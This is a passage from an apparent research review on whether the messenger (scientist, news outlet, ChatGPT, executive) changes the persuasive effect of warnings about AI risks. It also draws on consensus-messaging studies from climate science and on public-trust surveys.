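These results justify the phrase "minimal impact" better for beliefs about the environment than for support for regulation. For beliefs about the environment, the intervals exclude source effects larger than about 0.16 SD in either direction. The experiment would probably have detected an effect like the immediate average of 0.35 SD or more that Kumkale and colleagues found between credible and non-credible sources. For regulation, the interval for the negative message extends to about 0.2 SD in the scientist's favour, which is twice the size of the message effect. That is also roughly the smallest difference that Brodeur and colleagues designed the sample to detect reliably. They found no evidence that the source changed the warning's effect on support for regulation, but this is weaker than evidence that it made little difference.

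Brodeur and colleagues describe the result in their abstract as consistent with previous evidence, and they cite an experiment on heating choices by Hafner, Elmes and Read (2019) in which the messenger did not matter either. However, they write in their discussion that the messenger "generally did impact" the effect of the messages. This contradicts their results, so the word "not" is presumably missing.

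### Scientific authority in the news version

Brodeur and colleagues describe their two messengers as scientists reporting their findings and news media reporting on scientists' findings. If participants understood the second messenger that way, both versions had the authority of science, and the experiment tested only whether it helps to hear from the scientist directly.

The wording is less explicit than this description. The news versions don't mention a scientist, study, university or journalist, and they don't name a newspaper or broadcaster. Participants had to guess who had calculated that AI searches could use as much electricity as Ireland. Most people probably know that reporters rarely produce projections in terawatt-hours, and would assume an expert had made this one.

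Participants who followed the link could see this. The negative news version linked to an article by the Euronews journalist Hurst (2023), *Soaring demand for AI could see the technology consume enough energy*. The article credits the calculation to an academic in its first sentence and later names him as Alex de Vries, a doctoral candidate in Amsterdam. The positive news version linked to an article in the trade publication Utility Dive. What appears to be the same article on its sister site, Smart Cities Dive, credits a peer-reviewed paper from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in its first sentence. Brodeur and colleagues do not report how many participants opened the links, but probably few did, since the survey took five minutes and paid 75 cents.

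The survey itself added some academic authority to the messages. All participants first saw a greeting from a researcher at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada and a consent form that named the professor in charge. The page before each message described it as "information about the relationship between AI and the environment", without suggesting that the information might be disputed. A participant who distrusted the news could still have reasoned that a professor would not pass on false figures.

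The small source effect therefore has at least two explanations. Participants may have judged the warning by its content and ignored who delivered it, or they may have cared about the source but considered both versions scientific. Kumkale and Albarracín's finding that a credible source persuades no better than an unnamed one makes the second explanation more plausible, because readers of the news version could have assumed that whoever produced the figures was competent. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by adding a version in which the news article presents the figures as a journalist's own estimate or credits them to an AI company.

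The results are little evidence about sources with conflicting interests, because neither a scientist nor a journalist has an obvious stake in how much electricity AI consumes, whereas an AI company does. They are more useful to people who publicise environmental research on AI. Whether a short summary cites the scientist or the news coverage seems to matter little for changing beliefs about the environment.

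### Trust in scientists and news media

In the control group, average trust in information from scientists was 74.3 out of 100, compared with 46.5 for news media. This gap makes the similar results for beliefs more informative, because participants who paid attention to the source had a reason to discount the news article.

It is uncertain whether participants were paying attention. The survey asked them to identify the source immediately after they read the message, but Brodeur and colleagues do not report the answers. At the end, the survey asked which two topics the study had examined. People in the news groups were more likely than those in the scientist groups to choose "Media Bias" along with "Artificial Intelligence", which suggests that some had noticed the reference to news.

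Brodeur and colleagues had planned to exclude everyone who failed to choose both "Environment" and "Artificial Intelligence". But the messages affected those answers, so the exclusions could have undone the benefit of random assignment, as with Chapman and Li's attention check. Brodeur and colleagues therefore relaxed the rule, which kept 111 more people in the sample, and published the results under both versions. Under the original rule, the scientist's advantage on regulation falls from 4.3 points to 3.2, and to 2.4 if the analysis also omits the control variables.

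The control variables in the main analysis include baseline trust in scientists, news media and social media. Adjusting for trust makes the estimates more precise and corrects for chance differences between the groups. For example, people who read the positive messages happened to trust news media about 3 points more than the control group before reading anything. But the analysis still estimates one average source effect for everybody, so opposite reactions from people who trust scientists and people who distrust them could cancel out, as may have happened with the UN's name in Chapman and Li's experiment.

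Brodeur and colleagues preregistered analyses by level of trust that might have revealed such a pattern, but left them for future work. The paper's methods section lists the messenger's perceived credibility as an outcome, but the questionnaire contains no credibility rating. It is therefore unknown whether participants found the scientist's version more believable but changed their views by the same amount, as Hovland and Weiss's students did with the article on cinemas.

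Brodeur and colleagues also note that their online survey measured what people said they would support or buy, whereas real purchases also depend on cost and on other members of the household. They do not know how long the effects last or whether repeated messages would strengthen them. They suggest studying how the framing of a message interacts with trust in particular institutions, such as technology companies and governments.

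## Experiments varying expertise and expert agreement

Readers may have thought both versions of Brodeur and colleagues' messages came from experts. Researchers can avoid this problem by varying the speaker's expertise directly instead of comparing named institutions. They can also vary how many experts agree, since readers might dismiss one worried scientist as an outlier but would find it harder to dismiss most of a profession.

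Researchers have varied both expertise and expert agreement in messages about AI, but the experiment on expertise attributed different texts to experts and non-experts, and the experiments on agreement described AI's benefits rather than its risks. The best measurements of the effects of expert agreement come from research on climate change.

### Expert and non-expert influencers

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise and emotion*, showed 102 university students in China a series of mock Weibo posts that criticised AI. They modelled the speakers on 22 real influencers with verified accounts and more than 300,000 followers, hiding their names and photographs. The experts in this pool included established scientists, executives of leading AI companies and professionals who regularly recommended AI products. Raters scored how expert each profile seemed on a five-point scale, and Liu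 and colleagues kept the six profiles with the highest averages (3.28 to 3.83) and the six with the lowest (1.61 to 2.39). Because scientists and executives both counted as experts, the experiment cannot show whether they differ in influence.

Liu and colleagues used ChatGPT to write 200 short negative comments about AI, and thirty annotators rated each for emotional arousal, or intensity of feeling. The study attributed one intense and one calm post to each of the 12 speakers, and every student saw all 24.

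The experts' 12 posts differed from the non-experts' 12, so any difference in students' reactions might come from the posts rather than the speakers. Liu and colleagues could have avoided this, as Hovland and Weiss did, by swapping the experts' and non-experts' posts for half of the students.

After each post, students rated on seven-point scales how useful and easy to use they found AI, and how anxious they felt about it. Two of the anxiety questions were about whether AI might harm humans in pursuit of a goal and whether it could pose substantial risks to society. These topics are closer to catastrophic risk than electricity use is, but the survey had no questions about regulation.

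Students rated AI as slightly more useful after criticism from experts (4.77) than from non-experts (4.58), a difference of about 0.17 SD. Average ease-of-use ratings were 3.91 and 3.83, a difference that was significant in only one of the study's two tests. Intense posts also made AI seem more useful than calm ones did (4.83 against 4.52).

Intense posts caused 0.71 points more anxiety than calm posts when the speaker was a non-expert, and 1.05 points more when the speaker was an expert. According to Liu and colleagues, intense posts caused about the same anxiety whoever wrote them, and calm posts from experts caused the least. If so, the gap was larger for experts because their calm posts caused about a third of a point less anxiety than non-experts' calm posts.

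Liu and colleagues suggest that students distrusted the experts and reacted against their criticism, and they advise science communicators to exploit this "paradox". The evidence for it is weak. There was no control group, so the experts' posts may have only lowered students' opinion of AI less than the non-experts' posts did. The profile of someone who runs an AI company or recommends AI products might also remind readers that AI is useful, regardless of the post's content. And a warning can make AI seem both more dangerous and more capable, which would explain why the intense posts raised both anxiety and perceived usefulness. Perceived usefulness is therefore a poor measure of whether a warning worked.

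The p-values for anxiety are also too low, because the analysis treats about 2,400 ratings from 102 students as if each came from a different person.

A simpler way to vary expertise is to change only the speaker's title. *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) varied the display names on medical posts on X. Two professional titles each made posts more credible than no title, with no significant difference between the two. Adding a link to a scientific source had no significant effect. But the study measured only credibility, so the results don't show whether a title changes what readers believe about medicine.

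### A climate scientist or ChatGPT as the author

Kim's (2025) University of Missouri dissertation, *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust*, varied both the named author of an article and how much the article relied on experts' authority. The articles were about climate change and flooding in Miami. Although the subtitle mentions "AI-assistance", AI appeared only as a possible author of the articles.

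Of the 1,435 American participants, 1,162 read an article about Miami and the rest read an unrelated one about Nobel Prize winners. About half of the Miami articles named ChatGPT as the author. The others named James Preston, an invented climate scientist and journalist, and showed his photograph. The text was otherwise the same.

Participants rated the article 0.29 points less credible on a seven-point scale (about 0.2 SD) when it named ChatGPT as its author. The author's name had no detectable effect on whether they accepted the article's claims (0.11 points lower for ChatGPT, 95% interval about −0.3 to 0.1) or on their support for climate policies (a difference of 0.01 points, 95% interval about −0.2 to 0.2). As in Hovland and Weiss's experiment, a difference in credibility did not produce a matching difference in persuasion. The result also agrees with *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated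 Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, which used policies on which people held weak opinions, chosen so that the labels would have a good chance of making a difference.

One possible reason is that half of the articles quoted scientists and cited institutions such as NASA, so readers could trust those experts even if they distrusted ChatGPT. If this were the reason, ChatGPT's disadvantage should be larger in the articles without quotations. It was 0.19 points larger there, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

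Kim also reports that ChatGPT's name raised policy support among people who considered AI more reliable than humans and lowered it among people who didn't. The interaction was significant (p = 0.002). However, participants answered the questions about AI's reliability after reading the article, so seeing ChatGPT's name may have changed their answers.

Kim's pre-tests show that readers can easily miss or disbelieve an attribution. In one, the article named a human journalist and introduced a climate scientist at Princeton, but 39 of its 53 readers thought ChatGPT had written part of it. Kim then made the author's identity more prominent. In the main experiment, 88% of those who read an article by ChatGPT identified the author correctly, as did 97% of the other participants.

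### Citing experts or explaining their methods

Kim also compared two kinds of evidence, which the dissertation calls testimonial and demonstrative. The testimonial article cited scientific institutions, quoted experts and emphasised their agreement. It also described the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The demonstrative article explained why seas rise, how tide gauges and satellites measure them, and how computer models produce forecasts. Both articles began and ended with the same predictions for Miami.

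Acceptance of these predictions was 0.20 points higher among readers of the demonstrative article (p = 0.02), or about 0.13 SD. The difference was 0.31 points among people with low trust in scientists and disappeared among those with high trust. This comparison is more convincing than the one involving attitudes to AI, because participants rated their trust in scientists before reading anything.

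The testimonial article differed from the demonstrative one in tone as well as evidence, so Kim's results don't establish that naming experts puts distrustful readers off. It quoted scientists calling the science "unequivocal" and its conclusions "indisputable". Readers of the demonstrative article were less likely to feel that it was trying to manipulate them or make decisions for them, possibly because it lacked such language. Kim could have separated the effect of naming experts from the effect of tone by adding a version that cited the same experts more modestly.

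Neither kind of evidence detectably increased support for climate policy. Together, the Miami articles raised acceptance of the predictions by 0.81 points compared with the control group, about half an SD, but raised policy support by only 0.11 points (p = 0.39). Kim points out that the articles did not explain how any policy would reduce the flooding. A warning about AI that mentions no remedy may have the same weakness.

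### How expert agreement might change opinion

The gateway belief model, which the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues developed for climate change, describes how expert agreement could influence support for policy. Many people underestimate how many climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Telling them that 97% agree raises their estimate, which makes them more likely to believe in human-caused climate change and to worry about it. Belief and worry then increase their support for action. *The gateway (mis)belief model* describes the mental shortcut that links the higher estimate to belief and worry as "consensus implies correctness".

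Agreement may also change how people see the scientists. In *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), a survey experiment with 2,545 Americans, the perceived credibility of climate scientists accounted for up to about 40% of a consensus message's effect on belief in climate change. Readers may take agreement as a sign of expertise, which makes the two difficult to separate.

The original experiment, *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, found the predicted pattern at each step, and *The Gateway Belief Model* replicated it with 6,301 Americans. But researchers randomly assigned only the message, so the evidence for the steps after perceived agreement is weaker. Zhang's planned mediation analysis would have the same limitation.

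An effect that passes through several steps also tends to shrink. Suppose a message raises perceived agreement by 0.5 SD, each SD of perceived agreement raises belief by 0.2 SD, and each SD of belief raises support by 0.3 SD. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect on support of 0.03 SD. Researchers would need more than 17,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect by comparing the support of people who did and didn't see the message. They could find a significant indirect effect and still detect no difference in support between the groups.

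*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) gives a realistic idea of how large these effects are. Researchers randomly assigned 10,527 people to a control message, the 97% message, or a longer version that added that 88% of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis. The table shows the effects of the 97% message relative to the control.

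| Outcome | Effect in SD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

The message corrected people's estimates of agreement but barely changed their own beliefs, and it had no clear effect on support for action. Some people may have raised their estimates by repeating the number they had just read. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* reports that consensus messages still reduce misperceptions even if every answer at or near 97% was a repetition. So the correction is probably real, but a large change in perceived agreement does not guarantee a large change in beliefs or support for action.

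Participants came from online convenience samples, 68% had a university degree, and their average estimate of agreement was already 85% before they saw any message, so they had less to learn than many other people would. The message corrected estimates more among people who trusted climate scientists less, mainly because they started with lower estimates. This is compatible with Kim's finding that distrustful readers responded better to an explanation of methods, because a person can learn that scientists agree and still not believe them.

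The effects of these messages reflect both the claim about climate change and the number of scientists who accept it. To separate the two, researchers would have to attribute the same claim to one scientist in one arm and to many scientists in another.

### Agreement about the benefits of AI

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applies the gateway belief model to AI used for social good. In two preregistered experiments, researchers at the University of Maryland, Texas Tech University and Stony Brook University found that consensus messages led participants to perceive more agreement among scientists. This perception strengthened hope and favourable beliefs about AI, which increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness.

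These effects are indirect. The abstract doesn't give their size or the number of participants, and it doesn't report whether people who saw the messages supported AI research more overall than people who didn't. Given the climate results, the overall difference could be very small.

The path through beliefs was stronger among participants who had a low opinion of scientists' ability to work together, and the path through hope was stronger among those who had a high opinion of it.

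The messages were about benefits, so the experiments do not show that a consensus warning about AI would work. A warning would have to act through worry rather than hope, and it is usually meant to build support for restrictions rather than for more research. Good and bad news about AI also may not necessarily have equal and opposite effects, as Brodeur and colleagues' results on AI's effect on humanity illustrate.

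### Disagreement about catastrophe

A more basic difficulty for a consensus warning about AI catastrophe would be that AI experts disagree. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, considers it effectively zero. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 77% of the 111 experts surveyed agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

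A communicator could quote either figure accurately, but the choice would leave readers with very different impressions. Neither is a reliable estimate for the whole field, because only about 10% of the people invited took part and experts' views may have changed since.

Even 77% agreement may be too low to persuade people. In the 27-country test, adding that 88% of experts see climate change as a crisis raised perceived agreement by 0.23 SD, but it did not increase belief in a crisis, worry or support for action beyond the effect of the 97% message. The researchers suggest that participants already knew roughly how much experts agreed, or that 88% was too low to remove doubt, since even a little dissent can weaken a consensus message. If people already assume that nearly all AI experts are worried, telling them the true figure could make them less concerned.

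News coverage could also undo the effect of a consensus message. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* cites experiments in which news reports that gave sceptics disproportionate space lowered perceived agreement among climate scientists. Such reports misrepresent expert opinion on climate change, whereas a journalist who quotes both Yampolskiy and LeCun on AI is reporting a real disagreement.

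AI researchers also have no established way to determine what they agree on. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, take this on and learn from the IPCC. Surveys are a poor substitute while researchers dispute their value. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes one participant, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who later regretted taking part because the survey asked about human extinction without specifying how it would happen.

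Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, found that Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists. Agreement among AI scientists might therefore carry less weight than equally strong agreement among climate scientists.

Researchers can still test whether the number of experts endorsing a warning matters without inventing a consensus. They could show everyone the sentence from the *Statement on AI Risk* and truthfully tell one group that an AI scientist had signed it and another that many AI scientists had.

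## AI risk experiments that changed the message

Most experiments on AI warnings vary the warning and not the speaker, so they cannot measure a source effect. But they measure how much a short text changes opinion, which gives a rough idea of how large a source effect might be. If an article about the dangers of AI changes support for regulation by a tenth of a standard deviation, the name attached to the article will probably change support by less.

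### Headlines about extinction and about present harms

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines and their opening lines about AI's existential risks, a second read five about its immediate risks, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep tone and political slant consistent across the groups.

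The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the effect was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or roughly 0.2 SD if answers had an SD of about 1.2 points, which is common on such scales. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where the effect was 0.31 points. That is only about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it was not significant after correction for the number of tests (adjusted p = 0.25). The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses.

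The experiments showed no consistent sign that existential headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale (adjusted p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading about existential risks.

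The article's main text does not identify any speakers in the headlines. Real news stories about extinction often quote someone like Hinton or Altman, while stories about biased software usually quote other people. If the rewritten headlines kept such names, the groups read about different speakers as well as different risks, even with a uniform writing style. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for AI governance in the second experiment, but the article focuses on beliefs about risk and doesn't give that result.

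### A news article and support for regulation

An experiment from May 2024, funded by Georgia State University, reported effects on policy support. The researchers gave 877 Americans a 405-word mock news article about the risks of AI and 829 others an article of similar length about its benefits. A control group of 1,330 read only the short definition of AI that everyone saw. Both articles covered the same topics, including health care, public safety and education. The negative one warned mostly of everyday harms rather than extinction, for example that students might no longer learn to write.

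On seven-point scales, the negative article lowered expectations of AI's impact on daily life by 0.80 points and support for developing AI further by 0.67 points. It raised the perceived importance of federal regulation by only 0.21 points. The published p-values imply standard deviations of about 1.8 points for the development and regulation questions, so the effects were nearly 0.4 and about 0.12 standard deviations, respectively. Content also changed beliefs much more than support for regulation in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues. The positive article raised expectations by 0.40 points and had no significant effect on support for regulation.

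These estimates are flawed because the survey ended early for anyone in the two article groups who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, while the control group had no article to read. This removed the most impatient people from the article groups but not from the control group, which may partly explain why the control group was so much larger. Comparing the two article groups with each other is safer because both lost such people.

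The negative article also made participants less inclined to believe that science solves problems rather than creating new ones, by 0.22 points. This is a reason to check whether people lose some credibility when they give a warning, which Zhang's design makes possible, though the belief measured here is not trust in scientists as speakers. The researchers themselves suggested that future experiments attribute such articles to trusted and distrusted sources, such as scientists, a political party or an interest group.

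Shorter texts seem to have smaller effects. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested a single sentence that began "Some say" and warned that AI could "spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read it and 58% among people who read neither this sentence nor a positive one. This difference of about 3 percentage points left little effect for a more persuasive speaker to amplify.

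### How much room is left for the speaker

If a warning of extinction raised concern by 0.24 SD when a scientist gave it and by 0.16 SD when an executive did, the scientist would be 50% more persuasive, but the source effect would be only 0.08 SD. The main reason to expect small source effects on AI risk is that even a large relative difference between sources is small in absolute terms when the warning itself has a small effect.

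The gap between a trusted speaker and a disliked one could exceed either message effect, because a warning from someone readers dislike enough may push them the other way. Support dropped when Verasight attached Bernie Sanders's name to a proposal, which suggests that this is possible, at least for partisan speakers.

An attribution also takes up only a few words, and small changes of wording may have little effect when the substance stays the same. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 people seven or eight pages of excerpts about language models or recommendation systems. Half of the versions described AI in human terms, such as saying that models "think", and the others did not. The wording had little or no effect on views about losing control of AI, the replacement of workers or safety testing. Another 97 people read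 excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms, and their views changed substantially, so the survey could detect a change when the content was alarming enough.

This experiment is only loosely comparable to those that vary the speaker, because a speaker's name, unlike a verb such as "think", gives readers a reason to believe or doubt a claim. It does show that a manipulation can run through several pages of text and still barely change opinions about AI.

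### Choosing the most compelling message

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI risk to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions, each showing four messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

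The method ranks messages against each other, without a control group or any measurement of how opinions changed, so it can't show that warnings of extinction fail to persuade. A message can lose most of its comparisons and still raise concern, and Hoes and Gilardi's existential headlines did raise concern. People may also misjudge what would make them act.

The mental health theme had only three messages, and one of them, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it lowered the theme's average. Participants picked the other two as best about as often as they picked them as worst.

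Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and say they aim to mobilise the public. They propose campaigning on jobs and children to create demand for safeguards, such as independent audits, that could also reduce catastrophic risks. Because their result supports this strategy, an independent replication would be valuable. However, they say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they are unlikely to have hoped that such warnings would rank last.

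They also argue that films have taught people to associate an AI takeover with fantasy and dismiss it. In the focus groups in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek* after hearing about the attack on Hugging Face, but hearing about it still made catastrophe seem more plausible to them.

None of the comparisons among the 18 messages tested a change of speaker. The closest was a comparison of tactics, in which plain statements about risks to jobs and children did better than appeals to consensus.

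### Hawking, Musk and PewDiePie

Some studies use real news items that feature famous speakers. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes an early example by Alexia Georgiadis for the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise awareness of existential risks. In ten surveys of 50 people each, American and Dutch participants read or watched one media item. Before and after it, they ranked events that could cause human extinction in the next century. Georgiadis counted a person's awareness as having risen if AI moved up the list or appeared on it for the first time.

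Awareness rose in 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the item, with an average of 40%. The mean estimated probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

One of the ten items was a video of Elon Musk, and another was by the YouTuber PewDiePie. The physicist Stephen Hawking featured in a CNN video and a CNBC article, and the Dutch newspaper *AD* reported a warning from a former Google executive. The other five were articles in *Salon*, *Vox*, *The Washington Post* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, with no famous name in their headlines.

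The CNN video did especially well. One reader of the summary, Geoffrey Miller, suggested that this might be due to Hawking's scientific status and reputation as a genius. Another reader, Jakub Kraus, pointed out that the CNBC article was also mostly about Hawking and had unremarkable effects. About four and a half of the CNN video's six minutes were an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, and Kraus thought Barrat's smooth delivery might explain the result. Both explanations are guesses, and the data can do little to settle the question because the two Hawking items also differed in format, outlet, length and argument.

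Chance also makes the exact ranking of the ten items unreliable. If all ten had worked equally well, with a true rate of 40%, samples of 50 people would still typically have produced a gap of about 21 percentage points between the best and worst. The actual gap was 38 points, so some items probably did work better than others.

Even the average is hard to interpret. Georgiadis counted people who moved AI up the list as more aware but people who moved it down as unchanged, so random inconsistency could only raise the result. The study also had no control group, and some participants would presumably have added AI to their second list simply because the survey had made its subject obvious.

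### The same problem with outlets

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven items and 350 Americans, again 50 per item. This time it also measured concern on a scale from 0 to 10. The table gives approximate increases.

| Outlet | Speaker or author | Share with higher awareness | Mean extinction estimate (points) | Mean concern (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
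| *The Economist* | None listed | 52% | 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN | Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| *Time* | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| *Time* | Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | Not given | 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | Geoffrey Hinton | 30% | 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News video | The White House | 30% | 8 | 0.7 |

The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets are more effective. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups. The suggestion may be right, but the Fox items also had different speakers and content. The video showed the White House responding to concerns about AI rather than arguing for them.

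The table is hard to read as a ranking of either speakers or outlets. Hinton, one of the most eminent scientists in the field, would rank below Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher without a university post, and the two *Time* articles had very different effects on extinction estimates. The order also changes with the measure, since the Fox video matched *The Economist* on extinction estimates but came last on concern. Even the gap in awareness between 48% and 30% has a 95% interval of about −1 to 37 points.

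In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people at Harvard before and after a talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and a discussion in which Greg Kestin raised counterarguments. The mean estimate of the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Because everyone heard the same speaker, the study can't show how much of any effect came from Soares's standing rather than his arguments, the discussion or a wish to give the expected answer. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that they don't know whether another speaker would have had the same effect.

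Estimates rose by 12 points among people who had heard a little about the subject, but by 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. Many more people have now heard of it. According to *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share of Americans who named AI unprompted among three likely causes of extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in a later survey, though its author calls the measure rough. A news item that surprised people in 2022 might therefore sway fewer people today, whoever delivers it.

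None of these studies can show whether Hinton's name makes a warning more persuasive, because testing that requires varying the source while keeping the text the same.

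## Public trust in scientists, companies and government

Surveys of public trust are an imperfect substitute for experiments that nobody has run. Even if Americans trust scientists more than company executives, a scientist's warning about AI may not persuade more of them. Pollsters often ask whom people trust to build or regulate AI, and someone can trust a government to regulate AI without believing what its ministers say about it. Also, people who find one speaker more trustworthy than another may still change their minds by the same amount after hearing either.

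### Trust to develop AI and to manage it

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey of 2,000 American adults that the polling firm YouGov conducted in June 2018. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and the foundation Good Ventures funded it. Participants said how much confidence they had in organisations "to develop AI in the best interests of the public" and, in a separate question, to manage the development and use of AI. For each question, they rated five organisations chosen at random from a longer list, so about 600 to 830 people rated each one. The table gives the share who had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence.

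| Organisation | To develop AI | To manage AI |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | Not asked |
| US military | 49% | Not asked |
| Technology companies | 44% | 42% |
| Microsoft | 44% | 38% |
| Google | 39% | 33% |
| Facebook | 19% | 21% |
| Non-profit AI research organisation | 40% | Not asked |
| Non-governmental scientific organisation | Not asked | 38% |
| US civilian or federal government | 30% | 27% |

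Respondents trusted university researchers the most to develop AI, but the survey didn't include them among the options for managing it. It therefore can't show whether Americans would have preferred them to technology companies in that role.

People trust Facebook less than technology companies in general, so in a source experiment a message from "an AI company" may not have the same effect as one from a company that people know and dislike. The meaning of a label can also change over time. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe gave OpenAI as their example of a non-profit research organisation, but most people today would probably think of it as a company.

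### Trust to make decisions about AI

*New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a survey of 1,501 US adults that the Washington AI Network conducted with the polling firm Morning Consult in May 2026. The network is a forum for government, companies and researchers, and the sponsors of its 2026 gala included Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft. When asked whom they trusted to make decisions about AI, 54% of respondents said they trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some", while 47% said the same of the general public, 41% of state governments and 36% of Congress.

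The network reports that 13% of participants trusted the chief executives of AI companies "a lot" and 34% "not at all". This 13% isn't comparable with the scientists' 54%, which also includes people who answered "some". Since the network ranks scientists first, the share who trusted executives "a lot" or "some" must lie between 13% and 54%, and the published numbers don't narrow it further.

On another question, about whose judgement on AI regulation they would trust more, 34% of participants chose their own member of Congress, 26% chose an AI company's chief executive, and 40% weren't sure. Among the 18% of Americans who use AI several times a day, 44% chose the executive and 34% chose their member of Congress. If these preferences affect persuasion, an experiment comparing warnings attributed to an executive and a politician could give opposite results depending on how often its participants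 use AI. Researchers who recruit through online panels would benefit from recording this.

In 2018, by contrast, Zhang and Dafoe found that respondents had more confidence in technology companies than in the federal government to manage AI. Opinion may have turned against companies since then, but the change in wording could also explain the difference. People asked about "technology companies" might think of useful products, while people asked about "an AI company CEO" might think of a particular billionaire.

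In March and April 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked 2,000 adults from the survey panel of RAND, a research organisation, whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). The most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat this as having no opinion, although some participants may have distrusted everyone on the list. More than half of those who chose a type of institution picked a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. Private firms and the US government each received moderate support.

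Sargent and colleagues interpret these answers as views on who should oversee AI. But people might want a company to operate an AI system and a government to oversee it, and neither preference would show whose warning they would believe.

### Trust to give information

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked whom people trusted most for guidance on AI safety, which is closer to what a source experiment tests. The firm surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. University AI researchers came first, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five participants trusted nobody.

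According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 69% of participants named AI researchers or international bodies among the sources they would trust most. This figure doesn't measure trust in scientists alone, because it combines university and non-profit researchers with bodies that may not be scientific. The institute reports that AI companies and their leaders scored much lower.

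The ranking also depended on the question. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, national regulatory agencies second, independent scientific organisations third and the technology companies developing AI fourth. National regulators ranked high on this question although they were not among the leading sources of guidance.

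The source of a warning may affect some people differently from the average participant. Bryson Gillette tested participants' knowledge of what AI can already do, and the 15% with low scores trusted university researchers, non-profit researchers and the staff of AI companies about equally. An experiment that attributes a warning to either a scientist or an executive might find little difference in how this group responds. Thirty percent of those who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact trusted nobody for guidance on safety. Any speaker may find it hard to influence these people, though they also have less need of a warning.

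In the public relations firm Edelman's *AI Flash Poll Top 10 Findings* (2025), 78% of Americans trusted "someone like me" to tell the truth about generative AI. About as many trusted friends and family, and fewer trusted experts, chief executives or government leaders. Fortune (2025) reported that "someone like me" was on average twice as trusted as a chief executive or government leader across the countries in the poll.

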